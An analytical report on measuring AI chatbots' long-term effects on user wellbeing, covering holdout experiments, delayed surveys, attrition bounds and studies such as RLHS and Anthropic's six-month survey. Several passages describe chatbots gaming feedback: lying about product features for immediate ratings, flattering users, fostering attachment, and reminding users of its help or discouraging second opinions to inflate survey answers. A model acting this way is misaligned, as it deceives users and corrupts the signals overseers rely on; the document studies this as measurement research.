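About 4.3% of the people who saw the invitation were included in the analysis. The rate of completed surveys per display of the invitation was lower, at 3.1% in the no-ads group and 2.4% in the group with ads. This difference was statistically significant, and it weakens the comparison because random assignment of the full groups did not ensure that the people who answered were alike. If everyone who answers despite the ads would also have answered without them, roughly 23% of the no-ads respondents are people whose counterparts in the other group did not answer. In the worst case, those people would all come from one end of the range of valuations, and the ads group's median could correspond to anything from the 39th to the 61st percentile of the no-ads group.

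Nothing suggests that the bias was that severe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the answers by traits such as age, number of friends and recent activity, and got much the same result as without weights. Weights cannot correct for traits that Facebook did not record, such as irritation with the company. Early in the survey, people also had to say whether they would consider leaving for a month in return for money. Those who refused and declined to hear more never got an offer, so the medians probably understate how much users as a whole would demand.

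Four of the seven authors were employees of Meta, the company being studied, and had a financial interest in it. A fifth had worked there during the research. The other two declared no competing interests but had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. A Meta employee led the analysis and the development of the survey. The authors had registered a plan to use a second offer, but they dropped it from the main analysis because people's answers seemed to depend on the first amount they saw. The difference was still not significant when they included it.

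Their main caveat is that the estimate describes a partial equilibrium, in which one person stops seeing ads and everything else stays the same. If Facebook removed ads for everyone, the products on sale, their prices and the content of the feed could all change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think at least some of these wider effects would count in favor of ads.

The payment people demand to leave Facebook is also an imperfect measure of wellbeing. Heavier users demanded more, which could be because they enjoyed Facebook more or because they felt unable to stop. Logged behavior does not settle this, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 9.4% difference in time spent between the groups but contradict themselves about which group spent less.

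### Notifications, novelty and learning

Facebook's test of fewer notifications shows why the length of a holdout matters. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Facebook filtered notifications so that people received only relevant ones. Time spent on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group, which still received the old notifications. A two-week test judged by time spent would have rejected the change. In the title of a 2022 post, Meta credited the change with raising satisfaction as well as use. Sigerson and colleagues repeat only the result for time spent, without figures.

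YouTube saw a similar reversal after lowering the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had passed that of a holdout group after three months. Such reversals seem to be rare. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* thought that the published literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. They expected reversals mainly in a few cases, including changes to content quality. This evidence comes mostly from measures of use, and companies tend to end tests with very bad early results, so it is weak evidence of how often a wellbeing effect changes sign.

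Changes in the size of an effect are more common. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) distinguish novelty effects, in which people's interest in something new wears off, from primacy effects, in which their use grows as they adopt it. Both are forms of user learning, a change in response that comes from experience with the product.

Sadeghi and colleagues illustrate novelty with a Microsoft test that replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com homepage with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page rose by 4.7%. The extra button clicks then declined rapidly day to day. The researchers think people clicked because they expected the old button, and kept trying until they learned it had changed. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users further.

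One way to measure learning uses three random groups and two periods:

1. The first group has the old version in both periods.
2. The second has the new version in both.
3. The third has the old version in the first period and the new one in the second.

In the second period, the average answer in the second group is the sum of the users' normal level, the effect of the season, the initial effect of the new version, and learning. The third group's average has the same components except learning, because its members have only just switched. Subtracting gives

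learning = second group's average − third group's average

with both averages taken in the second period. Suppose that in June the people who have used a new chatbot since January report wellbeing 0.02 SD above the group with the old version, while those who switched in June are 0.05 SD above it. Learning is then −0.03 SD. A short test would have reported the 0.05 SD and missed the decline. The estimate needs a third group large enough to measure well, and the company has to plan for it from the start. Sadeghi and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no third group and has more statistical power, but is more easily misled if the effect of the change varies with the season.

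Google uses a related method to study how people learn to ignore ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes giving two groups different treatments for several months, then giving both the same treatment during a "post-period". Any difference in behavior during the post-period must come from what the groups experienced earlier. These studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years.

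A company could survey both groups about their wellbeing in a post-period, after moving them to the same model. If people who had spent months with a flattering chatbot still answered differently from the other group, their earlier use would have had a lasting effect. The company could not tell from the survey whether that use had changed their lives or only the standard they used to rate them.

### What breaks the comparison

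**Interference between the groups.** On a social network, people in a holdout group keep the old version but read posts by users whose new feeds reward different behavior. Suppose a ranking change makes the feed more enjoyable, which raises its users' wellbeing by 0.02 SD, but also makes everyone's posts angrier, which lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD in both groups. Users with the new ranking end up 0.03 SD worse off than before and the holdout group ends up 0.05 SD worse off, so the comparison shows a gain of 0.02 SD. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long-running experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on the people viewing them, not on their peers or on those who write the posts.

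Chatbot users can affect one another through friends and family, even though they don't fill one another's feeds. If people who confide in a chatbot call their friends less often, friends in the holdout group get fewer calls. Assigning whole schools or towns to one version would capture more of these effects but would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

People in a holdout group may get the withheld feature from another company. Suppose a chatbot's new memory feature raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and 40% of the holdout group gets the same benefit from a competitor. The difference between the groups shrinks to 0.03 SD. A harmful feature would look less harmful for the same reason. Excluding the people who switched would introduce a new bias, because people who seek out a feature differ from those who do not. The smaller figure is still useful because it measures how much the launch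 changed users' wellbeing, given what rivals already offered.

The old version that a holdout group keeps can deteriorate as phones, websites and other services change around it, which makes the new version look better than it is. Companies also repair the old version, so it doesn't stay fixed. Spotify notes that most organizations still give holdout groups bug fixes and changes required for compliance, and that withholding a critical safety feature may not be acceptable. Its remedy for an outdated holdout is to release everyone in it and start again with a new group, which restores a useful comparison but ends the record of longer-term effects.

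The new version also changes during the experiment. Sigerson and colleagues point out that staff keep revising the treatment in many long experiments, so the final difference reflects a sequence of versions. Even without revisions, a ranking system that learns from its users' data will keep changing. If it learns from both groups together, behavior in one group can affect what the other sees.

If one version drives away unhappy users, its remaining users will look happier. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that this survivorship bias and related problems can account for more of a long experiment's result than the change being tested. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) makes the similar point that averages over active users can mislead when a change affects how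 many people keep using the product.

Counting the members left in each group will reveal many such problems, but it will miss cases where the two versions drive away equal numbers of different people. A better safeguard is to survey everyone originally assigned to each group, by email if they no longer use the product. In the no-ads study, only people who logged in could see the invitation. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how long respondents in each group had been on Facebook. Both medians were above 11 years and differed by only 11 days, and respondents with ads had been there longer on average. This is some evidence that ads had not driven many people away.

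### Holdouts for chatbots

A feed's operator can fairly easily keep a few users on an old ranking formula, but an old chatbot model needs its own computing capacity and continued safety work, and its developer will eventually withdraw it. Comparing the old model with its successor is also a crude test, because the new one may be more capable, faster and more flattering. If its users report higher wellbeing, the comparison won't show which of these changes was responsible.

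To study the effect of optimizing for user reports, a company could train the same new model twice, once with a reward based on those reports and once without, and randomly assign people to one of the two versions. Both would be current and could receive the same safety fixes. For the GPT-4o update, the holdout group would have received a version trained without the signal from thumbs ratings. Features outside the model, such as memory or reminders to return, are easier to withhold.

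Such a holdout could outlast any single model if the developer trains each successor in the same two ways and keeps everyone in the same group. People would then be held out from a training practice rather than a version, and the difference between the groups after two years would show the practice's combined effect across several models. If the developer can support only one model, it can move both groups to it and treat the following months as a post-period.

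A search of research preprints found no account from 2025 or 2026 of an AI developer running a randomized holdout in a live chatbot to measure wellbeing. The search did not cover news reports or company websites, and developers may run such tests without publishing them.

The nearest evidence comes from trials such as the one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which participants talked for a month with either relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbots. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but after the month the two groups' emotional health did not detectably differ (estimated effect 0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD). A developer that selected chatbots by users' mood during conversations would have chosen the relationship-seeking version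 and given its users no detectable lasting benefit. Everyone in this comparison had a chatbot, so it does not show how people would have fared without one.

Trials like this differ from a holdout in a live product, where people use the chatbot when and as much as they like. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials can make interactions less natural. It also lists dropout from scheduled participation as one difficulty of following people over time.

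When people choose how much to use a chatbot, comparing heavy users with light ones cannot show whether the chatbot caused any difference in their wellbeing. Fang and colleagues ran a four-week trial that varied the mode and type of conversation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recounts that their updated report found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. A developer comparing heavy and light users in its own logs would face the same ambiguity. With a holdout group, the developer could compare everyone assigned to each version, however much they used it.

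## Delayed follow-up surveys

Even a comparison with a holdout group can mislead if both groups answer right as a conversation ends, because the difference may reflect only the mood the conversation left. A delayed follow-up gives that mood time to fade and gives users time to see the consequences of their decisions. For example, someone who took a chatbot's advice to confront her manager knows two weeks later how the manager reacted.

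A delayed survey also gives the product less control over when the user is asked. A chatbot that has learned to get high ratings with a warm goodbye gains little from it if the question comes by email twelve days later. But if the chatbot triggers the survey, or if the survey always goes out exactly 14 days after a session, a system that talks to the user every day can still influence the user in the days before it. Choosing the date at random, say between day 10 and day 20, makes that harder.

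### Choosing the delay

At any point after a conversation, a survey picks up a mixture:

measured effect = mood left by the conversation + consequences that have arrived so far

Suppose flattering advice lifts a user's mood by 0.20 SD, and the lift halves each day. Suppose also that following the advice eventually lowers the user's wellbeing by 0.10 SD, with half of that loss arriving in the first week, half of the rest in the second, and so on.

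| Days after the conversation | Mood left | Consequences so far | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 SD | 0 | 0.20 SD |
| 1 | 0.10 SD | −0.01 SD | 0.09 SD |
| 3 | 0.03 SD | −0.03 SD | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.05 SD | −0.05 SD |
| 14 | 0 | −0.08 SD | −0.08 SD |
| 28 | 0 | −0.09 SD | −0.09 SD |

A survey on the third day would show no effect, and the company might conclude that the advice was harmless. Waiting beyond four weeks would reveal less than 0.01 SD of further harm, but more respondents would drop out and the rest would forget more.

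The right delay depends on how long most users take to find out whether the help was good. They may know by the next morning for a restaurant recommendation, after a month for interview practice, and after a year or more for a career change. A company can set a different delay for each conversation topic, but it should fix the delays before any answers come in. Otherwise staff could report the results from whichever delay makes the product look best.

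Some outcomes build up with use, so people don't discover them at a single moment. *Long-term Measurements* lists emotional dependence and loss of skill among the effects that grow with continued chatbot use or appear only after it. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which productivity rose at first and expertise then gradually eroded. For outcomes like these, the company has to set both how long people use the product before the survey and how long it waits after their last use. A survey one month after a single conversation and a survey after a month of daily conversations both reach people a month after they started, but only the second can detect an effect of repeated use.

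### A trial of personal advice

The simpler design, one conversation followed by a wait, suits studies of advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

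Eight of the nine conditions covered every combination of three features: a prompt that stressed safety, a prompt that asked for actionable advice, and access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, participants talked with the chatbot about their hobbies or interests. Participants completed wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last round, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between conditions.

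At the follow-up, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, who had discussed hobbies (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). The researchers also write that conversations temporarily boosted wellbeing, which is consistent with the first result if the boost is a change from people's own scores before the conversation. In that case, talking about hobbies lifted wellbeing for a while, talking about problems lifted it less, and scores had roughly returned to their starting level by the follow-up.

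A company that measured wellbeing only at the end of the session would have concluded that personal advice was worse for people than small talk. If it had tuned the chatbot on that score, it would have had a reason to steer users away from discussing their problems. The immediate measure underrated the advice in this case and would overrate flattery, and measuring later corrects both errors.

Delaying the survey was not enough by itself, however. At the follow-up, participants also rated whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and the difference was just as large in the hobby group. A company that asked only its own advice-seekers would have heard that following the advice helped, but not that people said the same about advice on hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal details raised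 the follow-up wellbeing score by 0.05 compared with withholding them, but even then people were no better off than the control group.

The null result is limited because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and many in the control group also acted on its suggestions. If following any chatbot suggestion raised the wellbeing score by 0.10, the expected difference between the groups would be only 0.10 × (0.756 − 0.595) = 0.016, well inside the interval. A small average difference also could not rule out serious harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues counted those whose depression or anxiety scores worsened markedly or crossed a clinical threshold. About 6–8% did so in each condition, with no sign that advice made it more common. The trial also used a filter to block harmful replies before they reached participants, and it did not recruit people in crisis.

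### Four weeks of use

The same design would have been the wrong way to measure dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), combines two trials. In one, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

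Both trials used five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. The researchers produced them by adding different multiples of a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activations. They preferred steering to written instructions because participants could less easily override it in conversation.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19 points, so each trend accounted for about half of the change.

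Attachment grew while the appeal faded. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers used to measure separation distress. This distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with more strongly relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, because participants were about to lose daily access to the model. A survey in the third week would have missed that increase. Users of a commercial chatbot rarely face a planned ending, so a company that wants to measure dependence may have to survey them during an outage or after it retires a model.

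Despite this attachment, the researchers found no detectable effect on social health, which covered loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10 SD), just as they had found none on emotional health. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics, a difference of 0.06 SD.

In the single-conversation trial, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect a month later on emotional health, social health or the desire for future AI companionship. In the trial with four weeks of use, they raised that desire by nearly 6 points. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this contrast is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each trial. It still suggests that a delayed survey after one conversation cannot substitute for studying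 repeated use.

Ratings from one session may be accurate about first sessions, but a developer who used them to compare versions would have seen nearly three times the advantage in engagingness that remained by the twentieth session. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and also produced the most attachment, so selecting for appeal would also select for attachment. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on such ratings may be one reason current chatbots are so sociable.

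Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were similar for both kinds of version and stayed level over the month. This suggests that a developer can learn more about usefulness than about charm from a single session. One exception was that people who discussed emotional matters found the chatbot less helpful over the weeks, compared with people who discussed politics.

### What users report once they have acted

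Both trials gave people a chatbot under supervision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, with automated tools that analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the user might come to hold false beliefs or hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

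In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues think this may reflect a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but add that some people may want to defer.

Some users came back and described what had happened after they acted. Those who had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages drafted by Claude often regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The recipients had blocked them, rejected them or started a fight. Users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money.

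A delayed survey would probably catch the first kind of harm, because the user learns from the other person's reply that the message was a mistake. It would be much less likely to catch the second, because a user who still believes the theory may well thank the chatbot for revealing it. These accounts come from roughly 50 instances of each kind, and the method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they show that both reactions occur but don't establish how common either is.

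### Hindsight without the wait

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and a company cannot ethically let a chatbot give bad advice just to collect the regrets. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
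2. A second language model simulates the result, for instance whether the television has the feature the user wanted.
3. The user, or another model standing in for the user, rates the chatbot after learning the result.
4. Training rewards the chatbot for the rating given in hindsight.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses, using a large language model to play the users. The chatbot could see every product's features and the user could not. This let the researchers calculate how well each user had really done:

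- 0 if the user bought nothing;
- −1 if the product lacked the feature the user needed;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid.

A user who paid $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 would score 0.8.

When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, meaning that by the end the simulated users would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K screen, but none of the three on offer had that resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the truth. With hindsight training, satisfaction and the true score rose together. A study with human participants also found that hindsight training improved their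 satisfaction and their actual results.

A user who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. In the hindsight method, the simulator produces the outcome without access to the conversation, so the chatbot cannot raise its rating by making the advice sound more promising. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user.

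The simulator's errors could still distort training in another way. If it wrongly predicts that people who quit their jobs are usually happier a year later, a chatbot would earn high ratings by persuading users to quit. Such errors are much harder to find when the outcome is a person's wellbeing than when it is a product feature. The theory also takes the user's preferences as given, so it does not cover a chatbot that changes them.

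### Evaluation or training

A company that collects delayed answers from real users must decide whether to use them only to evaluate the product or also to train it. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies invite users to opt in to follow-ups, use the answers for evaluation at first, and train on them once researchers have validated them. Denton and colleagues and *Long-term Measurements* also call for turning long-term evidence into training objectives. They argue that such evidence usually arrives after a model is finished and rarely affects how developers build the next one. If companies never train on delayed answers, immediate approval remains the main reward, with all its known faults.

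One argument for keeping delayed survey answers out of training is that the survey stops being an insulated measure as soon as a company trains on them. The resulting score may be worse than an ordinary optimized score because it rewards more behavior. A thumbs-up on a reply mostly rewards that reply, while a survey answer given after two weeks rewards whatever the chatbot did during those two weeks that raised the answer. Good advice would raise it, but so would cheering the user up every evening, reminding him how far he has come since they started talking, lowering his expectations, or discouraging him from consulting a friend who might disagree. The training reward doesn't distinguish between these, and a longer delay gives the chatbot more time for all of them.

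Suppose one version of a chatbot gives advice that raises wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and users accurately report this gain two weeks later. A second version's advice raises wellbeing by only 0.02 SD, but it regularly reminds users how much it has helped, which adds 0.06 SD to the gain they report. The second version scores 0.08 SD, so training on the survey answers would favor it. If the company used the survey only for evaluation, the answers would be just as inaccurate and the second version would still rank higher, but nothing would have pushed the chatbot towards giving the reminders.

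The results also depend on what the survey asks. In the four-week trial, the relationship-seeking versions would have had no advantage on a question about wellbeing, but would have scored higher on a question about wanting an AI companion because of the attachment they had created. Denton and colleagues draw a similar lesson from recommender systems. Developers of those systems moved from counting clicks to optimizing "long-term value", but they mostly defined that value as continued use, which can accompany addiction or weaker relationships, so the longer horizon did not fix the choice of target.

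Training on delayed answers is also inefficient. A user who has one conversation each weekday, with 20 replies in each, receives 200 replies before giving one answer at the end of two weeks. Events unrelated to the chatbot will cause most of the variation in that answer. Anderson and colleagues describe more efficient substitutes. Developers could reward features of single replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement, or they could train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Developers would first need to check each substitute against real outcomes, and the chatbot could learn to exploit whichever one they used.

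Anderson and colleagues describe critics' objections that long-term follow-ups are noisy and biased and invite surveillance. They accept that such measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. They add that follow-ups can be voluntary and collect very little data.

Researchers might validate two-week answers by showing that they predict users' wellbeing six months later, but that result would come from a chatbot that had not yet trained on those answers. Goodhart's law applies once the answers become a training target, so they may predict wellbeing less well just when the company starts to rely on them. The company would have to repeat the check after each round of training, against answers it had not used.

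A workable approach is to train the product on some users' two-week survey answers and evaluate it with a different survey of held-out users six months later. Benefits that fade within weeks, like the improved mood in the four-week trial, would raise the first score but not the second. Any influence on users that lasts six months would still raise both.

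## Who answers later, and what they remember

A survey sent six months after people used a chatbot covers only those who still answer, and the chatbot may have influenced who answers. Users who became withdrawn may ignore the invitation, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Users who found demanding new jobs with the chatbot's help may be too busy to answer, which would make it look worse.

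Nonresponse means people who received an invitation never answer. Attrition means people answer one survey and then miss a later one. Attrition is differential when the groups a company is comparing lose different numbers or kinds of people.

### Response rates and bias

The error from missing answers depends on how many people are missing and on how much they differ from the rest:

error = share who do not answer × (average of those who answer − average of those who do not)

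Suppose two surveys cover users whose true average wellbeing is 6.7 out of 10.

| Response rate | Average of those who answer | Average of those who do not | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.00 | 4.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 6.77 | 6.67 | 0.07 |

The survey with three times the response rate has more than four times the error, because the few people it missed were doing badly. A low response rate makes a larger error possible, but the company cannot tell from the rate how large the error is.

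Errors of the same size cancel out when two groups are compared, but equal response rates do not guarantee that the errors are the same size. Suppose a new version of a chatbot changes nobody's wellbeing. Each version has 1,000 users: 500 contented users who score 7 and 500 struggling users who score 5. With the old version, 400 people of each kind answer, and the average is 6.0. The new version irritates struggling users and pleases contented ones, so 480 contented and 320 struggling users answer, and the average is 6.2. Both groups have a response rate of 80%, but the survey shows a false gain of 0.2 points.

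### Anthropic's six-month study

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of whether AI is good for the people who use it, ran into the attrition problem. The company surveyed 2,192 users of its chatbot, Claude, in March 2026 and 624 of them (28.5%) again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). The questions covered satisfaction with life and people's sense of their capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships.

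Anthropic also used interviews and records of how much each person used Claude. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that a version of Claude conducted the interviews, so a model related to the product could influence what people said in them. The wellbeing scores came from the questionnaire.

In March, about 70% of participants said their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same as in surveys of the general public. Time spent with Claude had almost no relationship with wellbeing. "Intentionality", meaning how far participants used AI deliberately and felt in control of it, was more strongly related. According to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, intentionality had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capabilities and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Some people give high marks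 to everything, which makes any two self-ratings correlate. When the researchers adjusted for this, the links with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened.

Between March and September, the average capabilities score of the 624 people fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The other three measures did not change significantly. The capabilities score fell by 0.27 points among participants aged 18 to 24, three times the average drop. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports that scores also fell among those aged 25 to 34, held roughly steady from 35 to 54 and rose slightly among those 55 and over, though it links this pattern to a single question about building new skills and knowledge.

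Scores on that question fell by 0.12 points, the most of any capabilities item. Anthropic thinks that people may have felt they were progressing more slowly. The wording supports this reading, since someone who is still learning, but more slowly, has reason to give a lower score. Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) also points out that the score was not a test of skill. In interviews, 25% of those aged 18 to 24 said that at least one of their skills had deteriorated, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported such a loss did not rate their capabilities significantly lower overall. The researchers suggest that some people now count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, the score could stay level while unaided skill declined.

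Attrition did not create the fall by changing who was in the average, because both figures come from the same 624 people. Comparing all 2,192 people in March with the 624 in September would not have had this protection. But the 1,568 people who left may have changed differently from those who stayed. If their scores rose by an average of only 0.04 points, the change across all the original participants would be zero:

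(624 × −0.09 + 1,568 × 0.036) ÷ 2,192 ≈ 0

People who had cut their use of Claude dropped out more often, according to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *Anthropic*. This makes the 624 who stayed unrepresentative, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Among them, increased use was associated with a slightly greater sense of capability, although the link was not significant under the study's broadest statistical correction. If the same was true of the people who left, the full group's score fell by slightly more than 0.09. Some people may instead have cut back because they had become confident enough to work without Claude, and their absence would exaggerate the fall.

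Even complete follow-up would not have shown whether Claude caused the decline, because Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users. Many young people start courses or jobs in September and may feel less capable for a while. People may also have volunteered in March when they felt unusually confident, then returned to their normal level. Claude also changed. 虎嗅网 reports that the share of conversations with clearly sycophantic replies fell from 8% in spring to 1% in September among women, and from 2.6% to 0.5% among men. A chatbot that flatters less might leave users with a lower but more accurate opinion of their abilities.

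The study therefore shows that these 624 people rated their capabilities slightly lower after six months, but not that AI caused the change. The participants were also paid volunteers, disproportionately heavy users and subscribers, who answered unvalidated questions written by Anthropic. The company is preparing a study of young people that will include non-users. Comparing them with users could remove the September effect, which both groups would share, but people who choose not to use Claude may differ from users in other ways.

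Random assignment avoids that problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness relative to the shorter one (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and a difference remained two weeks after people had gone back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). These figures imply standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.07, so the larger second coefficient is not evidence that the benefit grew. Any trial of this kind still risks differential attrition, because people who miss AI badly have more reason to quit a two-week break than a one-day one.

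### Putting limits on the missing answers

Analysts can allow for missing people without assuming anything about them. Each missing answer must lie somewhere on the scale, so they calculate the average twice, once with every missing person at the bottom and once with every missing person at the top. For Anthropic's September survey, where 28.5% of the original participants answered with an average of 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, the worst-case bounds are

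lowest possible average = 0.285 × 4.12 + 0.715 × 1 = 1.89

highest possible average = 0.285 × 4.12 + 0.715 × 5 = 4.75

These bounds assume only that the scale has fixed ends and the recorded answers are correct. They allow anything from a collapse in confidence to a large rise. Ruling out the possibility that all 1,568 missing people scored 1 requires an assumption about them, even though nobody expects that they did.

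To weight by the probability of response, analysts estimate how likely each person was to answer, using what they know about everyone who was sent the survey, and then weight each respondent by one divided by that probability. A respondent who had a 20% chance of answering counts as five people. AI companies are well placed to do this because they have usage records even for people who ignored the survey.

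Suppose 1,600 of Anthropic's original participants had kept up their use and 592 had cut it, and that 512 of the first group and 112 of the second answered in September. Suppose also that the capabilities score fell by 0.07 among respondents who had kept up their use and by 0.18 among those who had cut it.

| Group | March participants | September respondents | Weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
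| Kept up use | 1,600 | 512 | 3.1 | −0.07 |
| Cut use | 592 | 112 | 5.3 | −0.18 |
| Unweighted total | 2,192 | 624 | | −0.09 |
| Weighted total | 2,192 | 624 | | −0.10 |

The correction is small here and loses little precision, since the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted one of 591 people. It is valid only if everyone had some chance of answering and if, among people with the same records, those who answered resemble those who did not. The second condition would fail if people who cut their use out of disappointment did not reply, while people with identical usage records who had finished a project did. Weighting also makes the sample resemble only the March volunteers, who were not typical of Claude's users.

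Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, apply to randomized comparisons in which one group answers more often than the other. Analysts cannot tell which of the extra respondents would have stayed silent in the other group, so they try both extremes. Suppose a wellbeing survey had the response rates of Facebook's no-ads experiment, 3.1% and 2.4%. The steps would be:

1. Calculate the excess share in the group that answered more: (3.1 − 2.4) ÷ 3.1 = 23%.
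2. Remove the highest 23% of that group's answers and compare the two averages.
3. Put those answers back, remove the lowest 23% and compare again.

Apart from sampling error, the true effect lies between the two results if people were assigned to groups at random and the product change did not make some people more willing to answer and others less willing. This range applies only to people who would have answered in either group, who at these response rates are about 2.4% of those invited.

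The bounds are usually too wide to settle much about effects on wellbeing. If answers follow a bell curve, removing 23% of them from one end moves a group's average by 0.39 SD, so a measured gain of 0.05 SD gives bounds of −0.34 and 0.44 SD.

| Response rates in the two groups | Share trimmed | Distance from the measured effect to each bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% and 2.4% | 23% | 0.39 SD |
| 95% and 90% | 5% | 0.11 SD |
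| 95% and 94% | 1% | 0.03 SD |

If the two response rates differ by even one percentage point, the resulting uncertainty is more than half as large as an effect of 0.05 SD. A company that wants to measure effects this small therefore has to keep the rates almost identical.

Equal response rates don't guarantee an accurate estimate if the assumption about direction fails. In the invented example where both versions had an 80% response rate, the method would trim nothing and return the false gain of 0.2 points as an exact answer. The new version had made contented users more willing to answer and struggling users less willing. Comparing respondents' earlier scores across the two versions would reveal the problem, provided the company had surveyed everyone before the change.

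### Remembering the past few weeks

People who answer a delayed survey often have to describe a period they no longer remember in detail. When asked how they felt over the past month, they reconstruct it from how they feel now, a few vivid moments, and general beliefs such as "I am a calm person" or "this chatbot is good for me". A bad morning can therefore make the whole month seem worse, and a user who is convinced that a chatbot helps may remember more help than there was.

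In *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested how much an ending alone can alter memory. For a randomly assigned half of 682 patients, the doctor prolonged the examination by briefly leaving the tip of the instrument in place at the end. This was uncomfortable but less painful than the usual finish. These patients rated their pain in the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they also rated the whole, longer examination as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9.

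Pain during an examination is much narrower than wellbeing, but the result is relevant to chatbots that learn to say warm goodbyes. Even after the mood from a goodbye has faded, users may still rate past conversations somewhat more highly if the ending made them remember those conversations more fondly. Answers to "How do you feel today?" depend much less on memory, so the goodbye is less likely to affect them.

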